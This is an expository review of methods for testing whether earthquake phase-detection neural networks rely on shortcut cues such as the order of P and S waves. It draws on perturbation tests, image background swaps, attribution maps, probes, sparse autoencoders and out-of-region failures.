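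## How can one test whether a detector uses the wave or its surroundings?

To separate cues that usually occur together, a tester can use a perturbation test, which changes one part of the input, leaves the rest alone and measures the change in output. For a detector of earthquake S waves, it has four steps:

1. Mark the target, from the analyst's S time to the point where the shaking dies down.
2. Choose a change, such as adding noise to the signal or replacing it with noise from just before the earthquake.
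3. Apply the change to the target alone and then, at the same strength, to the surroundings alone.
4. Compare how much each change lowers the S score near the analyst's time.

The score has to come from near that time because the highest score in the window could belong to the other wave.

Marking the target is harder in a recording than in a picture. An object hides what is behind it, but waves add together, so the stretch marked as the S wave also contains the P wave's coda. Replacing that stretch removes both. The problem is worst close to an earthquake, where the coda is still strong when the S wave arrives.

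### Two measures of sensitivity

Thorossian (2026), in *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation*, defines the sensitivity of a model $f_\theta$ to a change $T_\delta$ as

$$\Delta(\delta) = \ell\big(f_\theta(T_\delta(x)), \hat{y}\big) - \ell\big(f_\theta(x), \hat{y}\big)$$

where $x$ is the recording, $\hat{y}$ the model's predicted label and $\ell$ the loss. If masking part of a recording lowers the probability of S from 0.95 to 0.20, the cross-entropy loss rises by $-\log 0.20 + \log 0.95 \approx 1.56$.

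Thorossian's examples of changes are masking a time interval, cutting out a band of frequencies and rotating the components. Rotation suits S waves well. Suppose a tester swaps the vertical component with a horizontal one only while the S wave lasts. Much of the sideways motion becomes vertical, but the order of the waves and the total strength of the shaking stay the same. A lower S score would suggest that the detector uses the direction of motion, although a detector that looks for a jump in horizontal shaking would also give a lower score.

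The formula gives one number per change, and a tester still has to compare the target with its surroundings. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, combined the two in one measure. They added random noise either to the object in a picture or to the background, and recorded the accuracy each time. With $a_{fg}$ for the accuracy when the object (the foreground) is noisy, $a_{bg}$ for the accuracy when the background is noisy, and $\bar{a}$ for the mean of the two, the relative foreground sensitivity is

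$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1 - \bar{a})}$$

The RFS runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. The denominator is the largest gap possible at the model's average accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy under background noise and 50% under object noise averages 70%, so the largest possible gap is 60 points and the RFS is $0.4/0.6 \approx 0.67$. A model with 70% and 30% has the same gap but an RFS of only 0.40, because its average of 50% allows a gap of 100 points. For a single picture, Moayeri and colleagues replaced the accuracies with the probability of the correct class, and the same would work for a single recording.

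Noise of "the same strength" can mean noise of equal height at every point or noise with the same total in each region. Equal height puts more total noise into the larger region, so Moayeri and colleagues repeated their analysis with equal totals and got similar results. The difference could matter more for waves. In a 30-second window with a 2-second target, the surroundings are 14 times as long as the target, so for equal energy the noise there must have an amplitude $\sqrt{14} \approx 3.7$ times lower.

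All the models classified at least 90% of ordinary pictures correctly, but RFS varied widely among them. It was lowest for one family of networks trained to withstand small changes designed to fool a model (adversarial changes). RFS also depended on the class: models were often more sensitive to the background when the object was a ship, apparently because they used water as a cue.

Removing a wave is a stronger test for an order rule than adding noise. A noisy P wave is still a burst of shaking before the S wave, so a detector that counts bursts may stay accurate whichever wave the tester disturbs. Its RFS would then be near zero, as it would be for a detector that uses both waves' shapes equally.

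### Why deleting the target is not enough

Suppose a tester replaces the target, the neighbouring wave or both with noise, and two detectors give these (invented) scores for the target:

| | Both waves | Target alone | Neighbour alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Detector 2 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Removing the target from the full recording lowers detector 1's score by 0.90, which looks like proof of an own-shape rule. But removing the neighbour lowers it by 0.75. The interaction measures how much the effect of one wave depends on the other:

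$$(0.95 - 0.05) - (0.20 - 0.02) = 0.90 - 0.18 = 0.72$$

The target raises detector 1's score by 0.90 when the neighbour is present and by only 0.18 when the neighbour is absent. For detector 2, the interaction is $0.90 - 0.91 = -0.01$, so its response to the target hardly depends on the neighbour. Yet removing the target while the neighbour is present lowers both detectors' scores by exactly 0.90.

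Deleting the target alone can't rule out a contrast shortcut. A detector that uses a rule such as "the second burst is S" also loses its score when the S wave is deleted, because the second burst is gone, even though the detector never used the wave's shape.

Part of the 0.72 interaction comes from measuring on the probability scale. A detector that treats the two waves as independent evidence multiplies the factors by which each wave raises the odds. For detector 1, compared with a recording that contains neither wave, the target alone raises the odds by a factor of about 12 and the neighbour alone by a factor of about 2.6. Multiplying these factors would give a score of 0.39 and an interaction of 0.16 when both waves are present. The actual score is 0.95, so most of the interaction remains after allowing for the scale.

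Replacing the S wave with a different burst of shaking, such as a passing lorry recorded at the same station, is more informative than deleting it. If the S score stays high, the detector has accepted shaking that lacks an S wave's shape. If the score falls, it uses at least some property of the S wave, though perhaps only its height or duration.

### Changing the neighbour instead of deleting it

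The interaction shows that a detector depends on the neighbour, but not which property of the neighbour it uses. A detector that relied on order, delay or relative height would perform worse when the neighbour disappeared. Other changes can distinguish these three possibilities, as the altered windows in the earlier table distinguish four rules.

*Shrinking the neighbour.* In the earlier example, A had a height of 2, B had a height of 10, and the detector labelled anything above 0.6 of the window's maximum as B. If a tester shrinks B step by step, the detector starts labelling A as B when B's height falls below 3.3, even though B is still the larger wave. A detector that identifies A by its own shape, or as the first wave, would label it correctly throughout. If an S detector uses an order rule, its score should stay high as the P wave shrinks, then drop sharply when the P wave is lost in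 the noise.

Multiplying a stretch of recording by a factor $k$ below 1 shrinks the noise along with the wave. Adding fresh noise with $\sqrt{1-k^2}$ times the original standard deviation restores the original noise level, because the variances of independent noise add up. If the wave is scaled to half its height, the added noise needs 87% of the original standard deviation.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, made graded changes of this kind to pictures by pasting objects onto backgrounds that matched them more or less well. Across the 35 models they tested, accuracy declined steadily, by 9 to 19 percentage points between the best and worst matches. The curve had a different shape when they defined a match by word meanings or a taxonomy instead of by similarity in trained classifiers. Wave height is a less ambiguous scale than how well an object matches its background.

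Moving the P wave while leaving the S wave in place tests whether the detector expects a particular delay between them. PhaseNet's training earthquakes lay within 140 kilometres of the stations that recorded them. If S waves travel at about 60% of the speed of P waves, the delays in training were at most about 16 seconds. A score that fell only at longer delays would suggest that the network had learned the usual ones. Moving the P wave by multiples of 2.56 seconds keeps its position relative to all the steps by which PhaseNet shortens its input.

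A tester can replace the P wave with one from a different earthquake, or with a burst that isn't a P wave. If the S score stays just as high with any burst, the detector only needs something to come before the S wave. If it stays as high only with P waves, the detector also depends on the P wave's shape.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) used such a comparison on 23,176 pictures of birds with two types of background. It measured how much each model's preference for its original answer changed after a switch to the other type of background, and after a switch to a different background of the same type. For three models, the first change was 1.67, 1.56 and 1.39 times as large as the second. Switching to a background of the same type therefore produced 60 to 72% as much change as switching to the other type. Without the comparison, a tester would have attributed the whole response to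 the type of background.

Another test is to reverse the order of the waves. Putting the S wave before the P wave makes order and shape point to different answers, whereas removing the P wave only takes one cue away. The two tests can give very different results. In the texture experiments by Park and colleagues, classifiers trained on perfectly matching textures got 36% of pictures right when the texture was removed, but only 11% when the texture pointed to a different object. The classifiers could use some information about the object, but the conflicting texture overrode it. A wave detector that does fairly well without the neighbouring wave might likewise fail when that wave is in the wrong place.

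Pasting the target into plain noise removes all the surroundings at once. *Deep learning detects uncataloged low-frequency earthquakes across regions* (Münchmeyer, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues, 2023) describes a suitable method, developed for another purpose. Low-frequency earthquakes are faint and often come in bursts, so analysts leave many of them unlabelled. The researchers averaged many recordings of repeating events to get clean waveforms, then added up to three of these to 60 seconds of real noise from Italy. This let them choose the number, timing and strength of the events.

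They trained and tested a PhaseNet-like detector on the mixtures. When the signal was stronger than the noise, the area under the curve was between 0.97 and 1.00. It stayed above 0.88 even when the noise had ten times the signal's power. But their waveforms contained both P and S waves, so these scores can't show whether the detector relies on both being present. One could test that by adding only one of the two waves to the noise while keeping its strength constant.

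### Background swaps in pictures

The most developed tests of this kind use pictures, where the background corresponds to the wave's surroundings. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) sorted pictures from the ImageNet collection into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. It then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of a random class. The table gives the accuracy of two copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network.

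| Trained on | Original pictures | Background from same class | Background from random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% |
| Only the nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% |

Both networks lost about 20 points between the original pictures and the random backgrounds, but the middle column shows that they lost them for different reasons. The pictures in that column have the same rough edges and traces of the old background as those in the last one, but their backgrounds still suit the object. The network trained on all of ImageNet lost 13.9 points to the editing and 6.0 to the mismatched backgrounds, while the other network lost 6.4 to the editing and 14.3 to the mismatch. A tester who compared only the original pictures with the random backgrounds would miss this difference and conclude that the networks depend on backgrounds equally.

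The editing loss may partly reflect real dependence on context, since even a background of the right class differs from the object's own. The 6.0 and 14.3 points are therefore cautious estimates.

Xiao and colleagues also looked for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead. The worst case was very different from the average case, and the same could be true of neighbouring waves.

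Later work has used stricter controls. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested 40 classifiers on eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background. Li used half of the classifiers to find the pairing of objects with backgrounds that was hardest for them, then tested the other half on this pairing with new photographs.

Before measuring anything, Li pasted each object back into its own surroundings and left out any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. Six of the 20 classifiers failed this check on the new photographs, although the pictures showed the same objects in the same scenes. For the other 14, average accuracy fell from 50.3% on random pairings to 43.7% on the hardest pairing, so that pairing was hard for classifiers that weren't used to choose it.

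Most of that drop came from two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. In the half used to choose the pairing, building backgrounds lowered accuracy on aeroplanes by 51 points compared with plain grey, but no background lowered accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points. An average over all classes would have hidden this difference. Anyone testing a wave detector should likewise report results separately for near and distant earthquakes and for strong and weak waves.

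### The objection from unnatural inputs

An altered recording may be unlike anything in the training data, and a detector might fail on it for that reason alone. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls this a critical flaw of methods that mask or replace parts of a time series. For instance, masking can leave a long run of exact zeros, which real ground noise never contains. A careless splice can also create a sudden jump in amplitude, and PhaseNet responds to such jumps.

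If accuracy falls after the tester alters part of the input, the cause could be the missing information or the unfamiliar input, and the fall doesn't show which. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) traces this version of the objection, the most concrete one, to Hooker and colleagues. Hase and colleagues answer that there is no ambiguity for one particular trained model, because the tester replaced part of the input and the output changed, and a model trained on altered inputs would be a different model.

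They still think unnatural inputs are a problem, but for another reason. Suppose a network learns to rate single words as positive or negative, and a tester measures a word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder that never occurred in training. The network's output for the placeholder depends largely on its random starting weights and its designers' choices, because no training example corrected that output. Every importance score then depends on this arbitrary output.

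The objection applies more to some changes to a recording than to others. A detector that scans continuous data will regularly see an S wave without a P wave, because some windows start after the P wave and before the S wave. A failure on such a window is a real error, whatever its cause. A gap filled with zeros almost never occurs in use, so a failure there may not matter in practice.

Even a large response may reveal little about what a detector uses. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) takes two versions of an input, such as a picture with its original background and the same picture with another one, and fades them in together from a blank state. At each stage, it records the difference between the model's scores for the two versions. If the scores differ at the end, it counts earlier differences in the same direction as evidence and those in the opposite direction as contradiction. If the scores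 end up nearly equal, it counts all earlier differences as fragility.

In an audit of 72 models on the nine-class pictures, the largest of these three parts agreed with separately measured behaviour in 96.4% of cases. The total size of the response agreed in 35.0%, about as often as a random guess among three options would. Changing how the pictures were faded in raised the total response by nearly 80%, but most of the increase was in fragility, and evidence barely changed. Fragility can have causes other than unnatural inputs, so the method narrows the question but does not settle it.

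Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on altered inputs so that they become familiar. They doubled each training batch by adding copies in which they had replaced most of the words, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six sets of texts. This remedy would interfere with the test for wave detectors. Training on recordings with missing neighbours could teach a detector to manage without them, so the retrained detector might pass while the one already in use still had the shortcut.

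### Making the test fairer

Filling the gap left by a removed object with realistic scenery avoids the most obvious traces of editing. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) uses this method because blacking out the animal leaves a jaguar-shaped hole, which still reveals its pose and how the photographer framed it. Xiao and colleagues found a similar leak. A network trained on objects against black backgrounds reached 23% accuracy on pictures with the object removed, where guessing gives 11%, probably because the size of the removed area hinted at the class.

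For earthquakes, noise recorded at the same station a minute earlier is a natural choice for filling the gap, with a gradual transition at each end. A generative model could also fill it, but might restore what the tester removed. Xiao and colleagues avoided such models because one might learn to fill a hole in a flower with an insect. A generator trained on earthquakes could put a P wave back before an S wave.

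It also helps to replace the surroundings in two different ways, to check that a result doesn't depend on one particular replacement. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) does this with pictures, comparing versions with a natural replacement background to versions with a neutral one.

Sham changes measure how much editing itself lowers the score. A tester can replace a stretch of plain noise, of the same length as the neighbour, with other noise, or cut out the neighbour and blend it back into the same place. If removing the neighbour lowers the score by 0.75 and the sham lowers it by 0.05, editing explains little of the effect. The sham has to match the real change closely. Removing a large wave changes the window's maximum or standard deviation, and therefore any scaling based on them, while replacing noise with noise does not. The comparison is fair only if the tester keeps the original scaling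 in both cases.

Natural recordings with only one wave need no editing. The easiest way to get them is to start the window after the P wave has passed. Any archive of earthquakes with long enough delays between the P and S waves can supply thousands of these windows. Some of the P wave's coda usually remains, so this tests the detector's dependence on the P wave's onset more than on its coda. *Making Phase-Picking Neural Networks More Consistent and Interpretable* reports that moving the window can also change the scores by itself. A matching control shifts the window by the same amount but keeps both waves in it.

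During a swarm, the S wave of one earthquake can arrive just before the P wave of the next. A window that starts between the first earthquake's P and S waves then contains an S wave followed by a P wave, so the reversed order occurs naturally.

Stations on the far side of the planet from an earthquake record P waves without direct S waves, because S waves can't travel through the Earth's liquid outer core. But these P waves have travelled thousands of kilometres and look different from local ones. PhaseNet does poorly on distant earthquakes anyway, so a failure there would be weak evidence that it relies on the S wave. Blocked heartbeat P waves have a similar drawback, since the disease changes more than one thing.

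Simulated signals offer more control. In *A Mutil-conditional Diffusion Transformer for Versatile Seismic Wave Generation*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to generate recordings for a chosen station, magnitude, P time and S time. They adapted it to one station in south-western China with 5,000 real recordings, generated 100,000 artificial ones and trained EQTransformer on the artificial ones alone. This detector found 99% of the waves in 3,000 real recordings, and 99% of its detections were correct. The published EQTransformer found 31% of the waves, and a version fine-tuned on the 5,000 real recordings found 49%.

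This is good evidence that the generated recordings resemble real ones in the features EQTransformer uses, but weaker evidence that each wave has a realistic shape. If EQTransformer learned from the generated recordings that the S wave is the second burst, it would also do well on real recordings, where the S wave comes second.

Chen, Li and Guo (2023), in *Deep generative model conditioned by phase picks for synthesizing labeled seismic waveforms*, built a generator that needs only 100 earthquakes from one station for training. Its inputs are the delay between P and S and a list of random numbers that determines the other details. Changing the delay while keeping the random numbers fixed comes close to moving the neighbouring wave without splicing the recording. But the generator learned from real earthquakes, in which the shape of the waves varies with the delay, so changing the delay may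 also change the shape. Neither generator has a setting for producing an S wave without a P wave.

Simulations based on the physics of wave motion can calculate P and S motion separately and leave one out. However, Chen and colleagues note that they may miss detail at high frequencies, because scientists rarely know the structure of the rock well enough. A detector might miss a simulated lone S wave because the simulation lacks that detail, so the tester should first check that the detector finds the same S wave when the simulated P wave is present.

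## Can explanation maps and a look inside the network find the shortcut?

A perturbation test works only if the tester already suspects a specific cue, such as the neighbouring wave, and knows how to change it. Attribution maps seem to avoid this requirement because they score every part of a recording at once. If a detector uses the P wave to find the S wave, the P wave should score highly in the map for the detector's S output, but whether it does depends on how the method computes the scores.

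### How a map can miss the neighbour

A saliency map uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one sample of the input changed slightly. The map ignores the sign of that change. Grad-CAM, described earlier for PhaseNet, uses a deep layer instead of the input. If $A_k(t)$ is the activity of the layer's channel $k$ at time $t$, $T$ the number of time steps and $f$ the output, the map is

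$$M(t) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A_k(t)\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_k(t)}$$

SHAP removes parts of the input in every combination, which takes much more computation as the number of parts grows. Twenty parts have about a million combinations, so programs usually test only a sample of them.

A small example shows how far these methods can differ. Suppose a detector gives an S wave of height $b$, after a P wave of height $a$, the score

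$$f(a, b) = b\, g(a), \qquad g(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(a - 1)}}$$

The function $g$ acts as a switch: it is close to 0 without a P wave and close to 1 when the P wave's height is well above 1. With $a = 2$ and $b = 10$, the score is almost exactly 10, but it falls below 0.001 without the P wave.

The gradient is 1.0 for the S wave and 0.0045 for the P wave, so a saliency map shows the S wave about 220 times as bright. The P wave's gradient is small because the switch is already fully on, so making the P wave slightly taller or shorter barely changes the output. SHAP, which removes whole waves, gives each wave a score of 5. Integrated gradients gives the same scores, because the switch turns on halfway through as the two waves fade in together. Grad-CAM might show only the S wave, because deep layers mix information from both waves.

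SHAP shows here that the detector depends on the neighbouring wave, but not how the detector uses it. A detector that checked the shapes of both waves and required both would get the same even split. SHAP also works this well only because the two removable parts are the two waves, a choice a tester would make after suspecting the neighbour.

A shortcut that depends on a missing wave is even harder to find. Suppose the P score of a burst is $b\,(1 - g(a))$, where $a$ is now the height of anything that came before it. The detector then labels a burst as P because the ground was quiet beforehand. If silence is the baseline, SHAP and integrated gradients give the quiet stretch a score of zero, because replacing silence with silence changes nothing. The gradient there is also tiny, because the switch is fully off. All three methods attribute the score to the burst alone. Real ground noise would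 receive small scores instead of exact zeros. A baseline containing an earlier wave would reveal the rule, but choosing that baseline amounts to running a perturbation test that inserts the wave. A literature search found no study that checks attribution maps on a case like this.

Cues that vary together cause a related problem. In X-ray diffraction, a crystal scatters a beam into a pattern of peaks, and many of these peaks shift together when the material's composition changes. *SPEAR* (Raghavan, Pratiush and colleagues, 2026) points out that SHAP may then give several peaks high scores even if only one is responsible for the property that the network predicts. P and S waves also vary together, because a larger earthquake usually makes both larger.

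Raghavan and colleagues propose building the map into the network instead. An attention layer gives each point of the pattern a weight, and the prediction depends on the weighted sum. Without constraints, these weights tend to concentrate on the tallest peaks, so the researchers penalised abrupt changes in weight between neighbouring points and let training adjust how narrowly the weights concentrate. On real patterns, the map no longer simply followed peak height, and one peak it highlighted led the researchers to reassess their earlier analysis of the material. But the layers before the attention layer have already mixed information from different points, so a high weight on one peak can still reflect information from another.

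### How reliable are the maps?

Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, designed a test in which the right map is roughly known. They trained networks to output the height of the P wave, the R wave (the main spike of the QRS complex) or the T wave in each of an ECG's 12 leads, the simultaneous traces from different angles. A map for one lead should concentrate on that lead. If $a^l_i$ is the part of the map for output $l$ that falls on lead $i$, the share in the right place is

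$$s^l = \frac{\lVert a^l_l \rVert}{\sum_{i=1}^{12} \lVert a^l_i \rVert}$$

It is 1 for a map confined to the right lead and about 0.08 for a map spread evenly over all 12 leads. To check the timing, the researchers averaged the maps over many beats and looked for a peak at the right wave.

They compared saliency maps, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. The last of these passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each layer. Only the saliency maps were well focused in time, although Wagner and colleagues describe Grad-CAM as the most popular method for ECG networks.

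This result is of limited use for finding contrast shortcuts because the test assumes that the network measures only the wave itself. A network could estimate the height of a P wave partly from the waves around it. A map that correctly showed this would do badly on the test, while a saliency map could do well by leaving out the neighbouring wave, as in the example with the switch.

A larger comparison, *Signal or noise?*, applied 12 methods to 873,710 ECGs, using one median beat from each. The networks classified nine diagnoses, and all had an area under the curve above 0.95, but maps from different methods correlated only weakly with one another. The researchers also compared the maps that a single method produced for networks trained from different random starting weights. For most methods, the mean correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65, which means that one map accounts for 17% to 42%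 of the variance in the other.

Some of that variation may be correct, because networks with different starting weights can learn to use different cues. The maps from some methods had a clearer flaw. They still correlated with the originals after the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, which should have removed all resemblance. Those maps partly show the heartbeat itself instead of what the network learned about it.

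Perturbation can check an explanation map by altering the samples it highlights. If those samples matter, the label should soon change. *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023) tested seven attribution methods this way, using 16 kinds of alteration and three datasets. The best method depended on the alteration. On FordA, a set of sensor recordings, replacing the stretches highlighted by saliency with unusually low values changed the label of 2,088 of 3,601 recordings, compared with 2,049 for a version of SHAP. Occlusion, which scores each stretch by masking it, worked best when zeros replaced the highlighted samples.

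On FordB, a similar dataset, the version of SHAP changed 3,472 of 3,636 labels, but only after Schlegel and Keim had altered much of each recording. They suspect that the network took a shortcut by learning a range of values typical of one class and assigning everything else to the other. That would be an exclusion rule like the one described earlier for waves. The evidence is thin. They analysed the training recordings, and the network was right on 99% of those but only 70% of new ones, so it may have memorised many of them. The clue also came more from how the labels responded to the alterations than from which parts of the recordings the maps highlighted.

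### Can a map reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects?

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training data, confirmed that networks relied on them, and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations mostly failed, especially for shortcuts without a visible outline, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes pointed to a shortcut that the network did not use.

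Maps can do better when the shortcut and the intended signal lie in different places. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* describes such a case, from a study that Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published in *Communications Materials* in October 2026. The researchers trained two networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal structures in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction patterns. One network had first learned from everyday photographs, while the other had an additional stage of training on simulated diffraction patterns. Both were then fine-tuned on only 250 experimental patterns and did well on ordinary tests.

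Attention maps and robustness tests showed how the two networks differed. The one trained on simulated patterns used the diffraction peaks, while the other used background texture and pixel noise. Anyone who knows diffraction would recognise that noise is the wrong feature to use. But a map of an S-wave detector that highlighted both the P and S waves would not look wrong, because both are real parts of the earthquake.

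### Applause and laughter

The closest analogue to a neighbouring wave comes from sound recordings. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) paired each of five target sounds with a companion sound that often occurs with it. For each pair, they built two datasets of 500 clips per class. The companion was in every target clip in the first dataset and in none in the second. The clips of the other four classes were the same in both datasets and never contained the companion, so in the first dataset the companion identified the target perfectly.

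They trained one network on each dataset and tested it on clips with and without the companion. Each score below is the mean of two recalls, one for the target clips and one for all other clips. A network that never reported the target would score 0.5.

| Target (companion) | Trained without companion, tested without | Trained without, tested with | Trained with companion, tested with | Trained with, tested without |
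|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause (laughter) | 0.899 | 0.801 | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Dog (clock) | 0.856 | 0.821 | 0.791 | 0.797 |
| Bird (wind) | 0.762 | 0.845 | 0.889 | 0.713 |
| Car (male speech) | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.767 |
| Liquid (female speech) | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.847 | 0.579 |

Networks trained with the companion scored significantly lower in four of the five pairs when it was absent. The other clips were identical in both tests, so the whole fall came from the target clips. Recall on those clips fell by about 54 percentage points for liquid, 35 for bird, 26 for car and 15 for applause, twice the fall in the mean.

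These tests compare different clips, not the same clip before and after removing a sound, so the clips with a companion might be easier. The networks trained without companions provide a check. For liquid, such a network scored 0.829 on both kinds of clip, so training probably caused the entire fall. For bird, it scored 0.083 higher on the windy clips, so easier clips could explain nearly half of the 0.176 fall.

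Only the dog and clock pair showed no significant change (p = 0.433). A ticking clock is usually much quieter than a barking dog, so it may have been too hard for the network to use, which would fit the work on availability. Bolaños and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

They then tried to find the shortcuts from explanations alone. A program divided each clip into 100-millisecond pieces, silenced different combinations of them and recorded the network's output. It fitted a simpler model to predict that output based on which pieces were silenced, and used this model to score each piece. The program then kept the highest-scoring tenth of the clip and silenced the rest. Six audio-language models described what remained, and a language model condensed the descriptions of 30 clips per class into a few recurring concepts. A concept counted only if at least three of the six supported it.

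Three of the four shortcuts appeared clearly in the concepts, which included laughter for applause, male speech for car, and speaking for liquid. None of these appeared for the networks trained without the companion. Wind appeared only as "continuous sound", although one of the six audio-language models identified it as wind. No concept for the dog network involved a clock.

Some concepts were wrong or ambiguous. For applause, the method also returned "explosion", because dense clapping resembles one. For the applause network trained without laughter, it returned "crowd noise", and 21 of the 30 clips did have crowd-related labels. Bolaños and colleagues see this as a strength, since the method can find shortcuts nobody planted. But they didn't measure recall without crowd noise, so we don't know whether the network depended on it.

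The method partly answers Adebayo and colleagues' objection, because nobody has to name the shortcut in advance. It would be harder to apply to a contrast shortcut in waves. Laughter stands out in a list of concepts for applause, but "P wave" would look reasonable in a list for an S-wave detector. A list of sounds also leaves out their order, which may be all the detector uses.

Seismologists could still borrow the idea of looking for patterns that recur across recordings. They could line up thousands of earthquakes on the P arrival and average the maps of the S score. If a peak appeared at the P arrival regardless of how long the S wave took to follow, the detector would probably be using the P wave. They could then confirm this by removing the P wave.

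### Features inside the network

Instead of mapping the output back to the input, researchers can examine the numbers that a network computes in between. A *probe* is a simple model that predicts a property from these numbers. If $h$ is the list of numbers in one layer, a typical probe estimates the probability of the property as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}}$$

and training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the constant $c$. A probe that succeeds shows that the layer contains the information. It requires someone to name the property first.

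A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It rewrites $h$ as a sum of a few directions $f_j$ from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx c + \sum_{j} z_j f_j$$

Training makes the sum as close to $h$ as possible while allowing only a few of the $z_j$ to be nonzero for each input. A single number in $h$ often contributes to several properties, and the hope is that each direction will represent just one.

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, used both tools on a network for IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice that records the light produced when neutrinos interact. The network condenses each event into 256 numbers, and its final part, the direction head, uses them to estimate where the neutrino came from. The autoencoder's dictionary had 1,024 directions, or features, with an average of 16 active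 per event. The autoencoder reproduced the 256 numbers accurately enough that using its version instead moved the estimated neutrino direction by only 0.65° on average.

The clearest feature responded to bright events with few noise-prone light pulses. It separated them from dim, noisy events with an area under the curve of 0.91, and still 0.79 after the researchers matched the two groups on total light, number of pulses and other properties. By the usual standards of interpretability work, they had found a physical concept inside the network.

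Yet the direction head hardly used the feature. Setting it to zero changed the error in the estimated direction by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for unrelated features that were active about equally often. By comparison, replacing all 256 numbers with their averages moved the estimate by 56.4°. Writing the feature's typical values for clean events into noisy ones made no difference. Removing a whole family of 194 features that respond to clean events also made no difference in three of four autoencoders trained from different random starts. In the fourth, the output moved by about 10° because the family included a feature that the autoencoder needed to reconstruct the 256 numbers properly.

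Another feature showed the reverse pattern. It didn't reliably separate bright events from dim ones, but setting it to zero increased the error by 15.0° on bright, clean events. Raising it above its natural value also made the results worse. The direction head evidently depended on the feature staying near its normal value, but this doesn't show what the feature represents.

A simple case shows why finding a feature and finding its use are separate tasks. Suppose the S score is $v \cdot h$, and a probe has found a direction $u$ of length 1 that indicates whether a P wave has already passed. Removing that direction from $h$ changes the score by

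$$-(u \cdot h)(v \cdot u)$$

The probe works whenever $u \cdot h$ differs between recordings with and without an earlier P wave. But if $v \cdot u$ is zero, that difference does not affect the S score.

Whether a network uses a feature also depends on which output one examines. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a second head on the same 256 numbers to estimate the size of the direction error, and that head did depend on the feature for bright, clean events. PhaseNet has separate outputs for P and S. It has to represent the P wave for its P output, so a probe would almost certainly find that information even if the S output never used it.

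Failing to find a feature also proves little. In the IceCube network, the autoencoder found a clear feature for depth in the detector at the second layer (area under the curve 0.986) but none at the last. At the last layer, a probe predicted large direction errors with an area under the curve of 0.925, though no single feature passed the researchers' tests for these errors. A wave detector might likewise use many features together to represent that a P wave has passed.

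To find out whether PhaseNet's S score uses that information, a tester would have to remove it inside the network and measure the score again. This is harder than in the IceCube network, where the direction head receives only the 256 numbers. PhaseNet's skip connections carry signals past its deeper layers, so the tester would have to remove the information from those paths too.

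## How do such detectors fail on new data, and how is the cause established?

Earthquake detectors usually keep most of their accuracy in a new region, but do much worse on earthquakes far more distant than those in their training data. A contrast shortcut could contribute to this failure, because distance changes the time between the P and S waves. But distance also changes the waves themselves, so we can't identify the cause from the failure alone. Researchers who work on fake speech, cancer images and malicious prompts have faced the same problem, and their methods for separating the possible causes also suit wave detectors.

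### New regions and greater distances

In their 2021 benchmark, Münchmeyer and colleagues tested each detector on every dataset except the one it was trained on. Detectors trained on one set of regional earthquakes did only slightly worse on another. On GEOFON, a set of mostly distant earthquakes, none of these regional detectors reached an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.75, while detectors trained on GEOFON scored between 0.85 and 0.99. The AUC covers all thresholds, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain the gap. Training on a different set of mostly distant earthquakes largely closed the gap.

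Good transfer between regions is not evidence against a contrast shortcut. The P wave comes first in California, Chile and Italy, so a detector that relied on the order of the waves would transfer as well as one that recognised their shapes.

Distant earthquakes are a harder test. Aguilar Suarez and Beroza compared PhaseNet with SKYNET, their own detector for earthquakes roughly 110 to 2,200 kilometres away. For an earthquake off northern California, nearly 300 kilometres from the closest station, SKYNET picked 10 P waves and 8 S waves, while PhaseNet picked 3 P waves and no S waves. For another earthquake, in eastern California, PhaseNet did better than SKYNET at the nearest stations.

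In PhaseNet's output for the Chilean earthquake described earlier, the S probability at some stations rose a few seconds after the P wave, long before the real S wave arrived. At those stations' distances from the earthquake, a P wave travelling through the Earth's crust can arrive after one that took a faster path through the mantle below. A detector using the rule "the second burst is S" would label the later P wave as S. The early rise fits this rule well, but nobody has checked whether a second P wave caused it.

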